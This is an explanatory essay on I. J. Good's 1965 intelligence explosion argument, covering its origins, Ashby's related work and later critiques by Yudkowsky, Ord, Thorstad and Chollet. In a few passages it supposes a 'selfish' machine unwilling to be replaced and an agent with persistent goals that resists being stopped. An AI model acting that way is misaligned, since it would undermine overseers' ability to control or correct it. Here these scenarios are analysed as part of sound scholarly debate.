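# The ultraintelligent machine as a designer of machines in I. J. Good's 1965 intelligence explosion argument

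## Good's 1965 argument and the terms needed to read it

The British statistician I. J. Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines design better machines. He made the case for it in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than any human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, the machine would be better at it than any human engineer or, as Good put it, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

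Good said all this in three sentences of a 58-page paper. He spent most of the rest on how a brain, or a machine built somewhat like one, could remember things and understand language. The longest section, about twenty pages, is about groups of neurons. So the paper includes a fairly detailed guess at what an ultraintelligent machine would be, as well as a claim about what it would do.

### Good and the making of the paper

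Irving John Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and that year joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. He worked particularly closely there with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, as Cox (2013) recounts in *Good, Irving John [Jack] (1916–2009)*, Good's entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography. According to his curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good IJ Vitae* (2004), Good was the main statistician under Turing and then two later heads, and he produced more than half of the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer that attacked a German teleprinter cipher. After the war he lectured at Manchester, where he contributed to the design of one of the first stored-program computers. He returned to government codebreaking from 1948 to 1959, and from 1967 he held a research chair in statistics at what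 is now Virginia Tech.

Statisticians know Good as a Bayesian, someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence ought to raise or lower. According to Virginia Tech's obituary, *In Memoriam* (2009), he developed this approach partly from ideas he had used against the German Enigma cipher. In the 1965 paper, Good remarked that very few statisticians had accepted his view of reasoning in 1950 and that those who did were still a minority. He also expressed his forecast as a probability. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though no one did.

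According to his vitae, Good spent a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 advising IBM on information retrieval (finding the right document in a large store) and evaluating the Perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. He returned to both subjects in his 1965 paper, where he compared human memory to a library search and proposed building the ultraintelligent machine largely from artificial neurons.

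The paper grew out of two talks. Good gave the first in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 in New York, in the artificial intelligence sessions of an electrical engineers' meeting. The New York talk was published as a twelve-page piece on why semantics, the study of meaning, is relevant to building an artificial intelligence economically. Good's own bibliography, Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), lists the 1965 paper as a "much-expanded version" of that piece. This origin explains much of the paper's emphasis, since Good started from the question of how to build an intelligent machine at a bearable cost and considered what the machine might be worth as part of the costing.

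Good finished a first draft of the paper in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He was then a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analysis in the United States, though the title page gives his next addresses, Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. The ideas are therefore at least a year older than the paper's citation date of 1965.

Catalogues differ on that date. The paper occupies pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of the annual series *Advances in Computers*. Good's list dates it to 1965, as does the computer science bibliography dblp, in *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965). The Texas A&M University Libraries record, *Advances in computers. Volume 6* (1965), also gives a 1965 copyright date. But the publisher's online shop now lists the volume, Alt and Rubinoff's *Advances in Computers* (1966), under 1 January 1966, and any catalogue that copies the publisher's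 data will repeat the later year. The shop gives the same date for volume 7 of *Advances in Computers*. Two volumes of an annual series are unlikely to have come out together on New Year's Day, so the date is probably a default entered for old stock, and 1965 is the safer year to use.

### What Good meant by his terms

Good defines an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. It would have to be much better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. A computer that can only multiply faster than any clerk or win every game of chess falls far short of this definition.

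Good, who had been chess champion of Cambridgeshire, was wary even of chess as a test of a machine's ability. An ordinary program might beat a grandmaster just by using a memorised opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, with mirrored positions for the two sides. This would give 1,440 essentially different starting positions and leave little point in learning openings by rote. The suggestion is a side remark in the paper, but it suggests he would have accepted that a machine surpassed a person only if its ability held up without stored answers.

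Under Good's definition, any device that outperformed people in the required way would qualify, whatever it was made of, however it worked inside, and whether or not it had feelings or wishes. Good separately asked whether a machine could feel pain, and treated this as an ethical problem that such machines might bring.

*Intelligence explosion* is the looser of his two terms. Good gave it no rate or final level and wrote only that people would be left far behind. Later writers also moved its starting point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level artificial intelligence to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, whereas Good's explosion begins with a machine that already far surpasses us at everything, including machine design. An objection to the climb from human level upward may therefore be a good objection to the 2012 version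 without applying to Good's three sentences. He had views on that climb too, but they are not part of the definition.

An *artificial neural net* is a network of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. Each unit receives signals from other units and sends out its own if enough signal arrives. A strong connection passes on more of a signal than a weak one. Training strengthens or weakens connections according to how well the net performs, so nobody writes the rules that turn an input into an output, as a programmer does for an ordinary program. What the net has learned is stored in the resulting pattern of connection strengths.

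Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain a vast net of this kind, working closely with a conventional computer for the more formal operations. He acknowledged the guesswork, saying that he assumed a neural net "for definiteness". He guessed only about the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to predict what principles they would use.

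### Designing, building and deciding

"Design" is the most important word in Good's argument, but in everyday speech it also covers building something and deciding to have it built. An architect who designs a house works out what it should be, including where the walls go and what holds up the roof. A builder then puts it up. Someone else, usually the client, has decided that there should be a house and found the money. Even a brilliant design may never be built if nobody will pay for it.

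*Machine design* means working out what a better machine should be. Building that machine takes factories, materials and power, and deciding to build it takes someone with the authority and the funds. Good knew these were separate problems, because he worried about the money for the first machine. He estimated that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, $100 billion might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a human being, which implies about ten billion neurons. To measure the machine's value, he made up a unit, the keynes, based on an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keyneses, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. Yet he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of one keynes. That is £100 million, or about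 $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, several hundred times less than his $100 billion estimate. Even this sum, he added, might be hard to raise without building the machine first. He hoped that people and computers working in close partnership would achieve enough by 1980 or so to attract large grants.

Human beings, then, design the first machine, decide to build it and build it. Good claimed only that ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones. He did not say who would decide to build those machines or who would build them. The three sentences do not, on their face, require a machine that does everything itself, though a reader can easily imagine one and perhaps Good did too.

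A machine might design a *successor*, which is a separate, better machine, or it might improve itself through *self-modification*. Good's main argument is about successors, though he allowed that a machine could also change itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

### Two architects

Whether the designing machine also makes decisions depends on what kind of designer it is. Calling it "autonomous" is ambiguous because people use the word in two senses.

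*Operational autonomy* is the ability to carry a given task through without step-by-step direction. An architect commissioned to design a library on a sloping site has it. She works on the design for eight months, and nobody tells her where to put the stairs or how to keep the basement dry. She tries things and redraws the ones that fail. When the drawings are done, she hands them over and draws nothing more unless another commission comes.

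An architect who wants to build a city of her own may accept the same library because it pays for land or wins over a councillor, and she may design its front door to face a square she has yet to build. Between commissions, she buys plots, courts investors and turns down jobs that would not help her build the city. She has *goal-directed autonomy*, which means she chooses actions unprompted to advance goals that persist from one task to the next.

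The two women might be equally gifted, and a stranger who saw one finished drawing from each might well be unable to tell which was which. The difference shows mostly when a task ends, or when the client's wishes conflict with the architect's own. The architect of the library does have a goal, since she tries hard for eight months to make the stairs fit, but the client supplied that goal and it lapses with the commission. Goal-directed autonomy is also not just a higher degree of operational autonomy, because a hopeless draughtsman can dream of a city all his life and still need help with every staircase.

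Good used neither expression. The closest he came was his condition that the first machine be docile, which would mean something rather different for each architect. The architect who waits for orders would have to do little more than answer a question honestly, but the one with a city in mind would have to explain truthfully how to stop her from building it.

Even with the terms defined, several questions about the 1965 argument remain open. Why did Good expect the machine to do the designing, when people had designed every machine until then? What did he think it would be made of, and why did he think artificial neurons and a theory of meaning would enable engineers to build it? Did the machine need goals of its own, or was it enough that it designed well when asked? Good's earlier work is also a place to look for his answers, since by 1965 he had been publishing remarks on the subject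 for fourteen years.

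## Machines designing machines in the writings of Good and Ashby, 1951 to 1963

In 1965 Good supported his sentence about the intelligence explosion by citing three of his earlier pieces. Not all of them contain the argument, and the earliest never mentions machine design.

### A machine that does its own programming

In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) discussed *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, D. R. Hartree's short introduction to large-scale computing. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether future machines would "think for themselves", by which he meant handling symbols in a way that nobody could predict but turned out to be useful. Good replied that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently. He thought the difficulty was finding the right program, and that random numbers placed in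 the machine's store would make its behavior unpredictable.

He added that such a machine could become "a modern oracle". He thought it would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming".

This remark is about programs. A machine that wrote its own programs would be modifying itself to get more out of the valves and wires it already had. The review does not mention a successor machine or an intelligence explosion. Good's later use of the remark makes sense if the reader supplies a missing step, that a machine that can program itself can presumably also write itself a better programmer. Good may have had this step in mind in 1951, but he did not print it.

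### Ashby on whether a machine can outdo its designer

In a 1952 article, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of complex systems and how to regulate them), asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer. The question bears on whether machines can design better machines, because an old objection holds that a machine can't do more than its designer put there. Conant (1981) reprinted the article in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, in a chapter called *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. According to the chapter's introduction, Ashby's answer was that a machine can show more design than its maker put in, provided the maker lets it use information from its own experience. The extra design comes from the environment, which Ashby therefore counted as a joint designer.

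Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* uses chess to illustrate how a program can surpass its programmer. A programmer who spells out every good move gets a program that plays no better than she does. But if she programs it to examine more alternatives than she could and keep a more exact record of which ones succeeded, it will eventually choose better moves than she does.

"Design" here means how apt the machine's eventual behaviour is. A chess program that surpasses its author has become good at chess, but it has not worked out what a better machine should be. Ashby's argument shows that a machine can surpass its designer, which is all Good would have needed from it.

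Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby proposed a way to build such machines deliberately. He compared the problem with one that medieval engineers had faced. They knew that no lever or pulley gives out more work than a man puts in, and might have concluded that one man could never drive a factory. A stoker can drive one by shovelling coal, because the coal releases far more energy when it burns than he spends lifting it.

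Ashby proposed to amplify intelligence by amplifying selection. Producing ideas is easy, he argued, because a random process will eventually produce all of them. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, spell out a given trigonometric equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and the false equations just as often. He thought the ability to discard the wrong ideas distinguishes a genius.

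Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a man chooses between the only two plumbers he knows and asks his secretary to ring one. He has made a one-bit selection, but she must then find one telephone number among 50,000, a selection of about 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). Ashby concluded that a designer could likewise choose a machine that then did most of the selecting.

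In the machine Ashby described, the builder couples a selecting device to whatever needs changing, such as an economy, and designs the device to come to rest only when certain conditions hold there. Ashby's examples were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family income under £500 a year. As long as any condition fails, the device keeps sending random disturbances into the economy. If the combined system ever settles, it must be in a state that meets the conditions. Ashby proved this, and he had already built a small working example, the Homeostat. Its four boxes of components acted on one another, and a selecting device kept trying new settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until four needles stayed at their central positions. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

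The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. Ashby knew this and devoted the second half of the paper to the problem. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each, there are 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, too many to search at any conceivable speed of computation. If the components can be settled one at a time, only 100,000 trials are needed, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby hoped that real problems would be close to this easier case. In aircraft design, one of his examples, the search for the best combination of dimensions is fairly quick where the aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly as the designer alters them, because each small change shows which way to go next. The search becomes laborious near critical values such as certain Mach numbers (speeds relative to that of sound), where behaviour changes abruptly.

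Ashby thought of engineering design as a search that a machine might carry out, but he never suggested using an amplifier to design the next amplifier. He told his readers to distinguish carefully between "our problem", which was to design and build the solving machine, and the machine's problem, which was the one people wanted solved. Combining the two would also be difficult in practice, because the method needs a test for recognising a solution, and counting the unemployed is much easier than telling whether an untried machine would be more intelligent than the present one.

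### Good's lecture at IBM

Good proposed giving "our problem" to the machine in a lecture on 17 December 1958 at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it he cited Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* but neither of Ashby's articles on machines outdoing their designers, so he may have reached the idea independently.

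Most of the lecture is about brains and the perceptron, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine. In a simple perceptron, a grid of sensory points is randomly connected to a layer of association units, which feed the units that give the response. An experimenter trains the machine by strengthening the association units that contributed to a right answer. Good liked the aim but was unimpressed by the evidence. He reported that Rosenblatt had said his new mathematics replaced his earlier mathematics and was also wrong. The machine could apparently tell shapes on the left of its grid from shapes on the right, and there was "a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles. Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions included choosing a good name and attracting publicity and a $100,000 grant.

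The lecture also defines learning in general terms. An organization that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it changes the procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. A chess player who gives up an opening after repeatedly losing with it has learned in this sense.

The organization modifies its procedure by a method that is itself a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II. *Learning of type II* improves that method through experience. The chess player does this when she notices that she gains more from studying her lost endgames than from replaying her wins, and changes how she studies. Good added "and so on", since the way she judges methods of study could improve too. He conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex correspond roughly to higher and higher types of procedure.

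Type II learning resembles the intelligence explosion in that it improves the means of improvement, but Good did not connect the two. The definition does not imply acceleration, since each round of improvement might be smaller than the one before. Higher types of learning also need more experience. A player may need only a few games to reject an opening, but it could take months to find out whether a method of study works. Type II learning, as defined, also changes only the procedure and leaves the aim as it was.

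A machine that improves its own methods must be able to tell when it has succeeded, and Good's treatment of this problem came close to the difficulty with Ashby's amplifier. An automaton that could detect a better way of classifying its experiences, he said, could "reward" itself by reinforcing whatever had produced it, and so improve without making any outward response. Statisticians already had a formula for the easy case, in which the things to be classified are points that fall into clusters, that measured how well a classification separates them. For anything more general, Good wanted a measure of simplicity. A simple and cogent hypothesis would start with a higher probability, which evidence would then raise or lower through Bayes's theorem. No adequate measure existed, so people relied on a feeling of aesthetic pleasure, and the automaton would need a similar tendency.

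Good describes the explosion in a few lines on the last page. Once people have designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He writes that an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point, and that people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. He writes that the important thing will be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

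This is the earliest of the writings Good cited in which a machine designs its successor, and in it people put the machine to work. It also requires less of the first machine than the 1965 paper does. The machine has to be "good enough", apparently at designing machines, but it need not surpass anyone at other tasks, such as writing novels. Good gave no reason why the second machine should be able to design a still better third, although an explosion requires many such steps.

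Good also had a reason to expect rapid progress that did not depend on machines designing other machines. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". Engineers would then go from having nothing very good to having many excellent machines after "only a very short transition period". If a brain of nearly the critical size is useless and a slightly larger one is excellent, a small increase in size is enough to succeed, and engineers can then build copies. Good concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

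Good guessed the critical size and offered no measurements to support it. He gave his forecast a margin of error, expecting a really useful artificial brain to take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which from 1958 means some time between 1972 and 1988. The forecast assumed that such a brain would be built within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. He counted the vast number of neurons in the cortex as a reason for doubt. But he expected that within ten years electronic units would work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and he pointed out that evolution had been "extremely wasteful and blind" whereas engineers could direct their own selection intelligently.

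### The 1962 essay

The last of the three citations is to Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he helped edit. In it he described how people might arrive at the designing machine. He wrote that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. So the hard part might be to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he described as "totally unable to play draughts". After that, matching a baby's latent intelligence would take many times the money, and matching the baby Newton's only a small percentage more. Once people had educated the machine and taught it how it was built, they could "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine".

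Teaching the machine how it is built is a new idea here, and a sensible one, since a designer who knows how the present model works has a starting point. But the lesson might leave out a good deal. Good expected the machine to acquire many of its abilities through training, and he suggested in a note that people would credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decisions. Such designers could give the machine its wiring plan without being able to explain why it was clever.

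Good wrote that "an explosive development in science" would follow, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. Medicine and information retrieval would make giant strides every month. The machines would also design other things, including low-grade robots that would take orders from people, and would suggest how machines should communicate with one another. Good considered a selfish machine that might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. His remedy was to let it improve itself, for example by growing larger, instead of designing a successor.

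Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, the middle of his earlier range. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and other work needing only a little intelligence. This is in some tension with his earlier view that a mechanical brain would be of little use below the critical size. He thought it more likely than not that no ceiling existed. If there was one, the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way for machines to get past it.

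One of the book's editors objected in a bracketed note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. The editor had psychical research in mind, which is now a dated example, but the objection applies equally to machine design. If each better machine is much harder to design than the last, better designers might still make slow progress.

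### Computers in engineering design by 1963

Computers were already helping engineers when Good wrote, mainly by calculating and checking. Computer manufacturers ran programs on their existing machines to find errors in the wiring plans of new ones and to print the lists workers used to connect the parts. Computers were in a literal sense taking part in the design of computers, but only after engineers had decided what the new machine should be.

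Ivan Sutherland, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further with Sketchpad, the subject of his January 1963 thesis. Sketchpad let a person draw on a computer's screen with a light pen and set conditions, such as two lines being parallel or equal in length. The program then adjusted the drawing to meet those conditions. It could also work out the forces in the members of a bridge truss, but a person had to think of the bridge and sketch it first. Ashby would have recognised this arrangement, in which a person states the conditions and a machine finds a state that satisfies them.

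Good mentioned no engineering work of this kind in the lecture or the 1962 essay. In 1962 he pointed to programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems. One had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent with its own mirror image. Good thought some of the proofs were better than any the programmers would have found, which is a small case of a machine outdoing its designer, but he admitted that programs had not yet produced "much really original 'thought'". Two years later, in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, written for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) allowed that a computer could learn "after a fashion" and sometimes act "creatively", with the quotation marks his own. Good had no working example, even a modest one, of a machine that could work out a better machine than itself. He was extrapolating from board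 games and geometry, and from how fast he expected components and programming to improve.

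## The 1965 step from surpassing people to designing better machines

Good asked more of the first machine in 1965 than in his 1959 lecture, which let him derive its skill at design from its definition. Set out one claim at a time, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore far surpass any person at designing machines.
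4. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion.

Good's opening claim, that an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, is true by definition, and few people would deny that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The argument is weaker where Good moves from a machine that designs better than people do to one that can design a machine better than itself, and weaker still where he moves from there to an intelligence explosion.

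### What follows from "all"

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of these activities, so a machine that outperformed every novelist and mathematician but could not improve a circuit would not qualify. Good therefore needed no separate evidence that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, because this follows from his definition. The same reasoning applies to any other intellectual activity, such as writing sonnets.

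Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it follows that such a machine could design better machines than people can. But requiring superiority at everything also makes the machine harder to build. A machine that was excellent at design but bad at writing novels would not meet Good's definition, yet it might start an intelligence explosion just as well. Doubting that anyone will ever build an ultraintelligent machine therefore does not rule out an explosion.

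Good's definition also avoids an objection to some later versions of his argument. In the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) allows that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. If so, design ability need not keep pace with general intelligence. Thorstad was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had assumed that it would. Good did not have to assume this about his first machine, because a machine that lagged at design would not have met his definition.

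The claim that the machine could design something better than itself needs more support. An engineer who surpasses all her rivals might need only a week to design a bridge that took them a year, but her bridge would be no better if theirs was already as good as steel allows. The argument therefore requires that the first ultraintelligent machine can be improved. Good could have answered that people designed that machine, so a far better designer who began with the same knowledge ought to be able to improve it. It would also be a strange coincidence if the first design to work were the best possible. It is sensible to guess that the machine could be improved, though the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee it.

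### From a better machine to an explosion

Good goes directly from saying that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" to saying that "there would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have since questioned "Good's unquestionable". At least four things have to be true for the explosion to follow.

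A machine that can design better machines will not do so unless someone gives it the task or it starts by itself. Good did not specify in 1965 who would assign the task, though he mentioned a fictional machine that refused it. Yudkowsky deliberately sets motive aside and suggests first asking how fast a machine could improve if it tried as hard as it could, because if even that rate were slow, nobody would need to design a machine that held back. This is a good way to study the speed of an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that the machine is trying to improve.

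Someone also has to build what the machine designs. A successor that is only a better program can run on existing computers, and Yudkowsky expected an artificial intelligence to prefer such improvements to waiting for a new generation of chips. Good's machine would have relied more on new hardware. At his price of ten dollars per artificial neuron, a successor with twice as many neurons would cost twice as much, unless the machine also found a cheaper way to make them.

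For the process to repeat, "better" must include better at design. A successor that proved harder theorems and wrote better novels would be a better machine, but if it designed no better than its predecessor, it might have nothing to add to the next model. The word "all" in Good's definition guarantees only that an ultraintelligent machine designs better than any person, not that the second machine designs better than the first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such feedback, Ord (2026) treats this repetition as implicit in Good's passage, in which one system creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better than the last at the research that produces the next.

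Finally, the gains must not shrink too fast.

### How fast gains can shrink

If the first ultraintelligent machine designs one successor that is 10% better at design than itself, and each successor does the same, design ability will be about 10.8 times as high after 25 generations (1.1^25).

Now suppose that the first gain is 50% and each later gain is half the one before: 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on. Every machine is still better than the last, but the gains shrink so quickly that ability never gets past about 2.4 times its starting level.

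Ability can grow without limit even if the percentage gains shrink towards zero. Gains of 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and so on take ability from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and eventually past any level, because the sum of those percentages has no limit. Ability levels off only if the sum has a limit, as it does for the halving gains, which add up to 100%.

| Generation | Gains of 10% each time | Gains of 50%, 33%, 25%, 20%... | Gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5%... |
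|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 51 | 2.4 |

Anyone who saw only the first five machines would rank the steady gains last. Ord points out that, in general, we cannot tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode unless we also assume something about the form of later returns.

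Yudkowsky calls this a question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a machine gains by applying its improved abilities to further improvement. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the table's steady series, each machine adds 1.1 times as much ability as its predecessor added. Each adds exactly as much in the middle series and at most three-quarters as much in the halving series. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

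He then describes three possible worlds. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because each further improvement takes exponentially more work, so an effort of *w* yields an improvement of only log *w*. With logarithms to base 10, an effort of 1,000 yields 3. Adding 3 to the effort raises the yield only to about 3.001, so the process has nearly stopped. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. Artificial intelligence gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, and no single machine contributes more than a small part. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1, and a machine quickly uses its improvements to make more improvements by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

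Yudkowsky appeals to human evolution for the last of these. He argues that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability did not need exponentially more evolutionary effort. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified", but it does count against the idea that returns always collapse, at least up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about the range above us, where Good's machine starts.

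None of these figures includes time, though "explosion" implies speed. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy illustrates this on its blog with a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially without a wealth explosion. Twenty-five gains of 10% would take about six months if each machine took a week to design and build, and fifty years if each took two years.

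Fermi's reactor shows how much the delay matters. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction could not grow without the small fraction of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. According to Yudkowsky, if the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. He suggests that new sensors and robot arms might cause a similar delay for a machine, which would have to wait for someone to build them however fast it thought.

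Ord calls the time each trip around the loop takes the generation time. He proves that ability cannot become infinite by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. He thinks it much more likely that the generation time would reach a minimum, after which growth might settle into a fast exponential and later level off. Good never claimed that intelligence would become infinite, so the proof doesn't count against his argument. But he needed to know the generation time as much as the size of each gain before he could write "unquestionably".

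### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad disputes a stronger claim than Good's, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. He also has several reasons to expect the gains from self-improvement to shrink.

Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the fish left are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, and in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell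 eighteenfold, so they had to spend more money and employ more people to keep up that pace. A cleverer researcher may find ideas faster, but Thorstad argues that good ideas still become harder to find for every researcher.

He also expects bottlenecks. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Mining, power supply and chip manufacturing could plausibly make up the tenth that stays slow. There are also physical limits, since transistors cannot shrink much below a few atoms across.

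The evidence about drugs and chips is hard to dismiss, but it comes from research in which discoveries do not make the researchers better, as they would in a chain of machines designing better machines. Ord sets out an economic model that includes both this improvement and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Let A be the efficiency with which machines turn computing power into research. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in one another's way. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If machines do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling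 lowers the growth rate by about 13%.

The depletion of ideas would stop an explosion only if it outpaced the improvement in the researchers, and nobody knows either rate for machines that surpass every human. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of efficiency and leaves out intelligence because it is so hard to measure.

The difficulty of measurement also weakens another of Thorstad's reasons. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating, which Ord points out is the logarithm of the strength that determines a player's odds of winning. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously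 the right one. This doesn't refute the results on weather and oil, but "linear" is a weaker finding than it sounds until someone defines a unit of intelligence. The phrase "10% better at design" in the worked example needs such a definition too.

Thorstad's case is strong enough to rule out Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it weakens the rest of Good's passage less than one might expect. Good wrote that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, but an ultraintelligent machine has already done that by definition. If the machine surpasses everyone at inventing, people also need never invent anything again, whether or not it has any successors. If the gains stopped at 2.4 times the first machine's ability, Good would have been wrong about the explosion but still right about both consequences.

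Arguments that begin with a machine of roughly human ability lack this margin, because they rely on growth for the machine to surpass people at all. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical assessment of the recent criticisms, rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improving machines could change within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

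### One person and the organisation that designs machines

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but it takes a large team to design a modern computer, with software that checks their circuits, measurements from earlier chips and a factory whose engineers know what it can make. A machine could be a better designer than each of a thousand engineers and still do worse than the thousand working together. So if an organisation designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it does not follow that a machine better than any one of its members could improve on their joint work.

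Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technological artifacts. Good defined his machine by its intelligence, whereas a design team has a great deal of techne.

In 2017 the software engineer François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, used this gap to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that our ability to design artificial intelligence lies mainly in "our external, collective tools", and that civilisation as a whole will create any superhuman machine. That machine could not then create one greater than itself, he argued, "no more than any of us can." A clever child born 10,000 years ago, who never learned to read, would have invented very little, and a clever machine without our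 laboratories and libraries might do no better.

Chollet also responded to the proposal to give the machine laboratories and libraries. People have used better tools to make better tools for centuries, so the feedback loop that is expected to cause an explosion already exists, yet he judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back. On this view, replacing human engineers with far better ones would improve one part of the system while the rest continued at its own pace.

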